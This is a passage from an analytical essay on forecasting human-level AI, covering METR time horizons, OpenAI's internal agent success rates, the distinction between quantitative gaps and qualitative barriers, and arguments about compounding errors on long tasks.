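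The fitted curve is nearly flat for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 25-minute task is, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI system than a three-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4 and moves some of their horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, all three methods give nearly the same results.

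Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and one of their results strengthens the case for METR's chart as a measure of ability. Model 2 gives each AI system an ability score that does not have to be converted into hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Model 2's own horizons do. METR's straight line may therefore measure general ability at its tasks, which hours express somewhat inaccurately.

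The label in hours is the important part for premise 4. One step up the ability scale multiplies a system's odds of success on any given task by a fixed amount. That meaning is clear, but it has no obvious connection to human jobs. The figure of 167 looks like a working month only because the scale has been converted into hours. The tasks in the study take at most 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues beyond that. If tasks of 30 to 170 hours were about equally difficult, models would progress from the shortest to the longest very quickly, but if difficulty rose steeply over that range, they could be stuck for a long time. Kinniment and colleagues introduced longer tasks in November, which make it possible to check at least part of this range.

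The study assumes that the tasks are representative of real ones, that a single number can describe a system's ability, and that human time is a meaningful and well-measured quantity. METR's critics dispute much of this. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that researchers should publish time horizons together with plots showing how well human time predicts difficulty. It predicts difficulty well overall on METR's software tasks, but it did not in two studies they cite, METR's own work on video understanding and a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. They suggest that robotics may need a different measure altogether. If human time is a poor guide to what AI can do in most jobs, then a time horizon of any length cannot represent human-level performance across them.

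### OpenAI's records of its own research

Since September, OpenAI has published data on the tasks its researchers give to coding agents. These tasks are real work, so they were not selected the way benchmark tasks are. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
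| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more that *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* cites from the same report.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
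| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Broader categories differ less. For August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Success rates for monitoring a run and writing inference code differ by 54 percentage points. In October, doubling the length of a task lowered success by only 11 points. Task length may explain some of the larger difference if monitoring tasks are usually short. Even so, the kind of task seems to be a better predictor of whether an agent would succeed at OpenAI than the task's length. Mertens and colleagues found the same weakness in using the time a task takes a human as a predictor.

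These percentages depend on how OpenAI judges success, and they are less precise than a benchmark score because both the success rate and the human time are estimates. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in OpenAI's September report left out uncertain outcomes. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 40 of 100 tasks and clearly fail at 40, with the other 20 uncertain. Excluding the uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 50%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The September report also counted tasks as successful when a person had stepped in, which happened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Including these tasks in the success rate would greatly overstate what agents can do alone. TechRadar reports that tasks that appear complete can also contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

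OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change can raise the average success rate even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and inference code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks, overall success is 36%. If it makes up 60%, overall success is 57%.

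The mix of tasks could equally have become harder. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that between January and August researchers gave agents more complex and longer-running tasks. As people come to trust agents with harder work, success rates can understate how much the agents have improved. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's report which effect was larger. The article also reports that agents rarely did high-level planning. The success rate excludes work that researchers never delegate, so 46% is probably too high for research as a whole.

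Yet OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. In one survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. In another, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents that fail at more than half of their tasks can still save a lot of time if a researcher runs several at once and can quickly see which results to discard. The saving disappears if checking a result takes as long as producing it, as it may for work that calls for judgment.

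### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam uses this data to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares 80% time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmark trends imply. His Google data comes from the model card of Gemini 4 Argon, the company's newest leading model.

Naam estimates the benchmark horizon of recent models from the ECI. His estimate for the leading model on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's real-work horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. When he uses matching models for both horizons, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

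OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on Naam's figure of 12 minutes. METR's formula relates success rate to task length. Fitted to the two October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, it gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, reasonably close to Naam's figure. The 80% horizon is less certain because estimating it requires extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group.

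The benchmark side of the comparison is more doubtful, because Todd estimated the 80% horizon at only about three hours in September. The table shows what each estimate implies if horizons double every four months.

| Benchmark estimate | Ratio to OpenAI's real-work horizon | Doublings | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model, 26.7 hours (Naam) | 133 | 7.1 | 28 months |
| Matched models (Naam) | 33 | 5.0 | 20 months |
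| About 3 hours (Todd) | 15 | 3.9 | 16 months |

Even the smallest of these ratios puts real work well over a year behind the benchmarks.

Naam responds to three objections in an addendum, including that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. The table shows that using a different measure greatly changes the size of the gap but does not remove it.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he criticises Anthropic for the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. As The Rundown AI explains, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. This share can't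 be compared with OpenAI's rate of unaided success. To close even the smallest gap in the table, Anthropic's models would need a real-work horizon 15 times as long as OpenAI's, a lead of about 16 months at the recent pace.

The strongest objection to an 80% comparison is that some tasks researchers delegate are impossible, for example because the idea doesn't work or the necessary data don't exist. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, and for most of METR's tasks, at least one person succeeded. To settle this, OpenAI would need to measure how often its own researchers succeed at the tasks they delegate.

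METR's task times are also closer to those of a new hire or freelancer with little background. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, who know the code and the project, the same task would count as longer on METR's scale. For example, if a newcomer needs three times as long as an insider, OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours would correspond to about 6.6 hours on METR's scale, and its 80% horizon would also triple.

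### Lower performance and slower growth

Naam claims that AI does worse on real work than on benchmarks, and that it is also improving more slowly on real work, so the gap keeps growing. These two claims have very different consequences. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

If only the first claim is true, real work lags the benchmarks by a fixed time, and a forecaster can correct for this by adding a delay. If the second is also true, the delay grows with every doubling. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach a working month (167 hours), counting from October 2026. The benchmark row starts from the one-week working horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, and the others start from the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's data.

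| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, benchmark | 3.6 months | May 2027 |
| 2.2 hours, OpenAI's tasks | 3.6 months | August 2028 |
| 2.2 hours, OpenAI's tasks | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2.2 hours, OpenAI's tasks | 10 months | December 2031 |

The lower starting point costs 15 months. Slower growth could cost a few months more or several years.

Two companies' records of their own work provide good evidence that AI systems perform worse on real work than on benchmarks. This is to be expected, since both benchmarks and reinforcement learning favour tasks that a program can score. The size of the gap remains uncertain. At the 50% level it is a factor of about 18, but it would fall to six if insiders work three times as fast as newcomers, and impossible tasks might account for some of the rest.

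The evidence for slower growth is much weaker. Naam's comparison covers only a few months at one company, during which researchers may have changed what they delegated. The growth rate also depends on the success level. In the rough fit to OpenAI's March and October figures, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changes. This could be because agents still make frequent mistakes on short tasks, or because a fixed share of tasks is impossible, which would hold down the 80% horizon however capable the agents became. OpenAI could find out which explanation is right by having researchers attempt a sample of the tasks that agents failed, then giving the same sample to each new model.

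## What separates a quantitative gap from a qualitative barrier

OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the two- to eight-hour research tasks its staff give them. More scale will turn some of those failures into successes, but premise 5 requires scale to be able to do this for everything human-level work needs. That could fail in two separate ways: more compute, data and reinforcement learning may not remove a shortfall at all, or they may shrink it too slowly for anyone to afford closing the rest. This gives four cases.

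| Case | Effect of more of the present drivers | What would remove the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| On-trend gap | They close it at a cost developers can meet | Time and money |
| Unaffordable gap | They shrink it, but closing it would cost more than anyone could pay | A cheaper method |
| Design barrier | They stop helping before it closes | A different kind of system or training |
| Universal barrier | They stop helping before it closes | Nothing, for any machine |

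Only the on-trend gap fully meets the definition of a quantitative gap. An unaffordable gap shrinks with scale, but until someone finds a cheaper method, it delays human-level AI just as a barrier would. Design and universal barriers are both qualitative, but a design barrier delays human-level AI until someone finds another design, whereas a universal barrier would prevent it permanently.

A shortfall's classification can change when the drivers of progress change. Before 2024, developers did little to train models to reason at length, but now all the leading developers do this. A problem that needs long reasoning could therefore have been a design barrier for the chatbots of 2023 and be an on-trend gap today. Anyone who claims that "current approaches" can't do something has to specify which approaches they mean.

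### Telling the cases apart

A forecaster has to check whether performance rises with scale and then work out from the slope how much compute it would take to close the gap, because a rise alone doesn't show that the gap will close. Suppose a system gets 20% of its tasks wrong and a job requires an error rate of no more than 1%. The table shows three ways errors might fall as compute grows.

| Tenfold increases in compute | Errors halve each time | Errors fall by a tenth each time | Errors fall towards a floor of 5% |
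|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 16.2% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 14.6% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 13.1% | 5.9% |

If each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate, reaching 1% takes about 21,000 times as much compute. At the recent growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, the trend would close this gap in six and a half years, or in under four if algorithms also keep getting three times as efficient each year. If each tenfold increase cuts the error rate by only a tenth, reaching 1% takes 28 such increases, which nobody will ever pay for. If the error rate can't fall below 5%, no amount of compute is enough.

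After the first increase, the system that can never do the job has fewer errors than the one that improves slowly but without limit, so early gains are a poor guide to which case applies. Detecting the error floor requires several models spread over a wide range of scales, and enough test questions to tell an error rate of 6.9% from one of 5.9%. A flat line can also hide progress, as in the 50-step example from the section on scaling laws, where the first two generations scored almost zero even though performance on every individual step was improving.

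Another test is to change the task and see whether the model still succeeds. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes "shortcut learning", in which a network learns statistical associations that lead to correct answers in its training data for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of published problems but only 60% after a researcher changes the names, the numbers and the order of the facts, while people do equally well on both versions. Then 30 points of the model's original score came from something other than the skill the test was meant to measure.

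That comparison shows that the score is inflated, but to show a barrier, the researcher has to repeat it with later models. The skill is catching up if the drop shrinks from 30 points to 15 and then to 7, but not if the drop stays at 30 points while the original score climbs to 100%. Mitchell pointed out that by 2021 machines had beaten the human score on tests of question answering and reading without having those abilities in general. She wrote that it was still unclear whether larger networks and more data would supply them. Language models have since become far better at answering questions of almost any kind, so in this case shortcuts in early systems did not indicate a lasting barrier.

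Finally, a mathematical proof can rule out an ability no matter how much developers spend on training. Such a proof matters to a forecast only if its assumptions match the systems developers use and if people can do the task.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The classic argument against extrapolating from early success comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist who organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) recounts how his work in that field led him to describe "the fallacy of the first step", the assumption that once a computer does something new badly, it is only a matter of time before computers do it well. Bar-Hillel thought that going from bad performance to good was usually a much bigger step than going from nothing to bad performance.

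Bar-Hillel had applied similar reasoning to the computer scientist John McCarthy's 1959 proposal for programs with common sense. McCarthy had worked through a simple example, but Bar-Hillel saw an enormous gap between it and the general programme. In a comment reproduced in *Foundations of scientific research* (2012), he doubted that McCarthy had taken even the first step across it.

In 1967 Bar-Hillel used chess to illustrate the fallacy, saying that six or seven good opening moves don't show that a computer can play the rest of the game. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of MIT had announced that a program there played like a talented person with two years' experience. Bar-Hillel later went to MIT to play against it. According to Forbes, the program made standard opening moves within about a second each until Bar-Hillel changed the task by deliberately playing an unusual tenth move.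 It then took a minute and a half and made a terrible mistake.

His test correctly exposed a shortcut, but the weakness was temporary. Thirty years later a computer beat the world chess champion, largely by searching far more positions on much faster hardware. Machine translation improved through a change of method instead. Bar-Hillel had concluded that high-quality translation by computer was impossible, and the programs of his day, which relied on hand-written rules, never achieved it. Neural networks that learn from examples later did, so the barrier he had found applied to the design of those earlier programs rather than to computers in general.

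The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up Bar-Hillel's term. Mitchell quotes him describing the fallacy as the assumption that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in human-level AI, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

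In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) named three human ways of handling information that he thought digital computers could not reproduce: awareness at the fringe of attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and held that only two were programmable. He believed the other two would require computers "of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only prototype. He was therefore describing a design barrier that applied to every digital computer.

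Open Philanthropy (2016), in a review of past AI forecasts, called this critique by Dreyfus the most substantive of the early years. It was largely right about the hand-written programs of the 1960s but much less so about digital computers in general, since language models run on digital chips and handle ambiguous sentences well enough for everyday use. Some of Dreyfus's other barriers were only quantitative gaps, such as a limit on speed that faster hardware removes. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, ridiculed his claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

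### When a steady rise is evidence

Extrapolating the monkey's climb at ten metres a minute would put it on the moon, 384,000 kilometres away, in about 73 years. The fitted line would match every measurement until the monkey reached the top of the tree, which would take less than 12 minutes even for the tallest trees on Earth. An observer couldn't foresee this from the height measurements alone, without knowing that the monkey was climbing a tree and how tall the tree was.

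*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a short post about the same mistake, uses Mount Everest as its example, but adds that working on nearby problems can be worthwhile until the key parts of the real problem become clear. AI research has often progressed this way. Pretraining alone did not produce long, reliable reasoning, but it produced models that could reason a little, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that ability.

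A steady trend is good evidence that AI will reach a given level of capability when the remaining gap is small compared with the progress already made, and when closing it requires the same kind of progress. Both conditions hold fairly well for software tasks that a program can score. The time horizon doubled about 16 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and GPT-6 Astra, at a working week, and only two more doublings would bring it to a working month. The trend also continued as methods changed from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning, so its continuation does not depend on a single method.

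For most other professional work, the second condition is in doubt. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems close to winning everything until someone notices that it follows preprogrammed plans and has never faced an opponent or played with teammates, so its medals are no evidence of how well it would play tennis. Similarly, people do not test AI on managing a class of eight-year-olds or troubleshooting an underperforming team, because no current system is in a position to try.

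One reader objected that many of these examples concern access. An AI given a team's email and chat history might diagnose the team's problems quite well. Researchers can test this idea whenever developers give AI systems access to a new kind of work, by seeing whether performance soon starts to climb as it did elsewhere. Repeated successes would make it more plausible that performance will also climb on kinds of work not yet tried. METR's similar trends across several domains are some evidence for this, although those domains also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers.

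### A proven barrier and the way around it

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, are a rare case where researchers have proved a limit. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers and processes all the tokens in parallel within each layer. A longer input therefore requires more computation in each layer but doesn't increase the number of sequential steps.

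Some problems seem to require working through steps in order. Suppose someone puts a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups *n* times. A person finds the ball by following it from one swap to the next. Computer scientists model this process as a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer answering in a single pass can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer, whose size grows no faster than some power of the input's length, and whose gates can take a majority vote. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, the cup game is outside TC⁰, and no amount of training would enable a transformer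 to solve it in a single pass for inputs of every length.

If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, each pass only has to combine the last position with the next swap, because every token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. A thousand swaps then take a thousand short steps, and the model can follow the ball for as long as it keeps writing. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from writing different numbers of steps before it answers.

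| Steps written for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, and they found no concrete problem where it helps |
| About *n* | Any finite-state machine, including the cup game |
| About *n*² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as some fixed power of *n* |

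The gains follow from a proof that a transformer can carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for each token it writes. The proof uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture, but the limits in the table do not depend on those modifications. The proof also shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

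A real barrier to one way of using a network can have little effect on the field's progress. For example, transformers cannot follow long chains of dependent steps when they answer in a single pass, but getting around this limit did not require a new kind of network. By 2022, researchers were already prompting models to reason in steps, and in 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to do so at length.

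Written steps were an unusually easy solution because language models could already produce text, and a program could check the final answers to train the models further. There may be no comparable shortcut to an ability such as lasting learning from experience.

The example also shows that the four cases can overlap. The proof concerns inputs that grow without limit, and a deep enough network could in principle play any cup game of practical length in one pass. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Someone who tested only short games would see larger models doing better and conclude that the gap was on trend. For harder problems, removing the barrier can leave a gap too large to close. If a problem needs *n*³ steps for an input of *n* tokens, a model given 10,000 tokens has to write a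 trillion. Merrill and Sabharwal consider that many passes likely to be intractable in practice.

Universal barriers also exist. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. But nobody has shown that people can do this either, so the limit does not separate machines from professionals. To rule out human-level AI, a universal barrier would have to apply to every machine but not to the human brain.

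### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

An optimistic argument also starts from the brain. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, agrees with Dreyfus that progress on present tasks is a poor guide to what AI cannot yet do, but thinks relying on it usually makes people too pessimistic. He would extrapolate only for tasks that AI can already do with minimal competence. For other tasks, he recommends estimating difficulty from the resources the brain uses, the training data available and how hard it is to get feedback.

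Erdil cites several forecasters who assumed that future AI would be an improved version of the AI they knew. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers might take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could only perform tasks whose rules a programmer could specify. Deep learning soon proved them wrong. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities omitted programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering. More recently, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil considers that reasonable for somewhat better language models, but not for systems that can do things current ones can't do at all.

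His own estimate begins with an upper limit on the resources needed for human-level AI. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person reaches the age of 30 after about a billion seconds, so a human education takes around 10²⁴ operations. Leading training runs passed that level in about 2023. For most tasks, developers also have as much data as a person encounters. They lack the brain's learning algorithm. The size of the genome implies that the algorithm takes up much less than 100 megabytes, and the physics of computation implies that evolution used far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations to find it.

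Erdil then estimates how much computation people will need to find an algorithm as good. He puts the total used so far at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations and spreads the probability evenly over the 15 to 19 orders of magnitude between that total and 10⁴⁵. He expects cumulative computation to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of those orders of magnitude and gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true figure should be well above 10% because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more compute.

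The weakest part of the argument is the even spread, which is assumed for lack of evidence. Most of the computation so far also went into training and running models, and only some into finding better algorithms. The argument is much stronger against a universal barrier. Brains are physical systems that do professional work with limited resources, so anyone who claims that no machine could do the same has to explain what the brain has that a machine cannot have.

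Erdil also expected AI to become good at scientific reasoning sooner than its difficulty for humans suggests, because evolution refined human perception and movement over a very long time but selected little for scientific ability. Progress over the following year and a half fits this prediction well. AI systems produced new mathematics, while their time horizons on visual computer use remained far shorter than on programming. But anyone who expected progress to be fastest where a program can check the answers would have predicted much the same.

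### Doubts about current approaches

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). TechSpot reports that 76% of them thought adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists areas where the report found shortcomings, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of specific events and causal reasoning.

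A majority this large deserves some weight, but the answers don't show which barrier the respondents had in mind. Someone who expects a gap too expensive to close would answer the same way as someone who expects a universal barrier. The question also doesn't cover timing. A researcher who said in 2022 that scaling up pretraining would not be enough might feel vindicated by the move to reinforcement learning, but that move came quickly and progress sped up.

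The survey's results also depend on its sample, in which 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Academics have less access to unreleased models but also less money at stake in scaling. The survey predates most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, and a new one might well have different results.

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, but argues that AGI need not be far off. Researchers invented the transformer nine years ago, in 2017, so by Lindy's law the median wait for another advance of that size is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. Even if AGI needs an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance that it arrives within about five years.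 People who expect language models to become AGI predict similar waits.

Under this rule, the answer again depends on which date the forecaster counts from. The table extends Alexander's calculation to two other advances on his list.

| Next advance is as large as | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 25% chance of waiting more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning (2024) | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
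| The transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. If so, the last row is irrelevant. But the last column comes from the same calculation as the first, so anyone who accepts a 25% chance of another advance like the transformer within three years also has to accept a 25% chance of waiting more than 27. The rule is a reason not to be confident of a long delay, but it doesn't make a short one likely.

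The estimate is also for the next big advance of any kind, which may not be the one AGI requires. If only half of such advances would supply the missing ability, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 13%, and if AGI requires two of them, the expected wait is longer still. But the necessary idea may already exist. The transformer's importance became clear only after several years of scaling, and a method published in 2023 could be at the same stage now.

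Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries are gone, and replies that the number of researchers has grown enormously and that AI will soon add to it. He also considers the objection that a new method would take years to mature. He replies that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the chips are now in place. This second reply assumes that the new method runs well on those chips and can learn from data developers already have. A system that has to learn by working in real offices for months could not use a large data centre nearly as quickly.

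He claims more broadly that companies will try alternatives as soon as language models stop improving, and that scaling will then continue from where it stopped. The pause in pretraining supports this claim, since reinforcement learning restored progress almost at once. But that method was ready, and mathematics and programming had plenty of answers that could be scored. He also argues that companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while the present one still works. If so, companies haven't searched seriously in the nine years since 2017, and those years are little evidence of how long a serious search would take.

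Erdil's estimate of 20% by 2030 and Alexander's of 25% within three to five years both come from general rules for reasoning under ignorance. Neither is based on information about the missing ability itself, so the two estimates don't independently support each other.

### The limitations of current systems

To say more, a forecaster has to look at specific abilities. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues did this for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, using interviews, published research and a workshop. They described the systems of September 2025 and found that growing compute had driven much of the progress on those systems' weaknesses, but they were uncertain how much of the remaining progress would need new research ideas.

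AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), groups the limitations under six headings. Most of the experts it drew on believed that scaling language models would be enough for AGI, so even people sympathetic to premise 3 recognised these weaknesses. Some of the experts thought AGI was impossible without continual learning. AISI also proposed signs of progress to watch for, such as AI winning essay competitions with human judges or top journals accepting papers written by AI. The summary's seven-month doubling time for long tasks is already out of date.

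AISI did not sort the six limitations into the four cases. The placements below are based on the tests above, and most are open to dispute. None of the six is a plausible universal barrier, because people do all of these things with an ordinary brain.

| Limitation | Most plausible case | Disputed? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people a long time | On-trend gap | Partly | Whether the trend in software tasks extends to other work |
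| Complex environments | On-trend gap | Yes | Whether practice in simulated workplaces carries over to real ones |
| Reliability | On-trend or unaffordable gap | Yes | What each further reduction in errors costs |
| Tasks that are hard to verify | On-trend gap or design barrier | Yes | Whether training on checkable tasks also improves judgment |
| Adaptability, including learning on the job | Design barrier | Yes | Whether notes and longer inputs can replace lasting changes to the model |
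| Original insight | On-trend gap or design barrier | Yes | Whether success in mathematics extends to fields without proofs |

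## Errors on long tasks

Reliability is the easiest of AISI's six limitations to measure, because researchers can track how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Most forecasters treat unreliability as a solvable problem and disagree about what solving it would take, but some critics hold that language models can never become reliable on long tasks.

### The argument that errors compound

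The best-known version of this argument is Yann LeCun's. A language model is autoregressive, meaning that it produces one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of making the answer incorrect, and no later token can correct it. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If *e* is one in 1,000, a 100-token answer is correct 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. Training can lower *e*, but if it stays above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. PPC Land reports that LeCun concluded at a New York University seminar that such models "cannot be made factual", which would make these errors a design barrier.

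His slide included the condition that errors are independent, and in a 2024 interview he called this a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Miranda (2026) writes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is fine, but that whether real systems make independent errors they can't recover from is an empirical question. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that models routinely write coherent text thousands of tokens long, and that they sometimes revise an earlier mistake, which the formula doesn't allow.

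Correcting errors makes an agent much more likely to complete a long task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step of a 100-step task. It succeeds 37% of the time if it corrects none of its errors, and 90% of the time if it corrects nine in ten. At 1,000 steps, however, the agent that corrects nine in ten succeeds only 37% of the time. Correcting a fixed share of errors makes longer tasks feasible, but the success rate still falls exponentially with task length.

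A reliable check of the finished work can help more. If the agent can start again whenever its work fails the check, ten independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of success, give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. This is possible for a program with good tests, but usually not for a market analysis.

LeCun's formula therefore doesn't establish a barrier. It leaves open how often agents make errors that they fail to repair, which researchers can measure.

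### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord proposed a simple answer, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Success then declines with task length as a radioactive sample decays, and the 50% time horizon, or T50, is the half-life:

success rate on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T50)

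According to Ord, an agent with a T50 of one day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task but only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. His explanation was that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. His curve fitted METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable parameter for each AI model instead of two.

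The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. It therefore gives the time until the horizon at a higher success rate reaches the length of today's 50% horizon.

| Required success | Horizon compared with T50 | Doublings behind | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2.7 | 11 months | 18 months |
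| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 24 months | 42 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 38 months | 64 months |

If Ord's formula were right, continuing the current trend would be enough to close the reliability gap. Halving the failure rate would double the time horizon at every success rate, so requiring a higher success rate would delay reaching a given horizon by a fixed amount of time. If horizons doubled every four months, the 50% horizon would reach one working month in May 2027, and the 99% horizon would reach it in mid-2029.

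### Measured horizons at two success rates

METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, which can be used to test the formula. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a rival explanation that treats task length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's strength. In its simplest form, an agent succeeds on a task of length t with probability T50/(T50 + t). No risk accumulates during the task, and the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of T50. The table uses METR's older task set. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

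| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant failure rate | 80% horizon, difficulty rating | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 34 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 72 min | 27 min |

Both formulas work for the oldest model but overestimate the newest model's 80% horizon, Ord's by a factor of 3.4. Noise could account for much of this error. The low end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 110 minutes, and from that value Ord's formula would give an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the measured 27.

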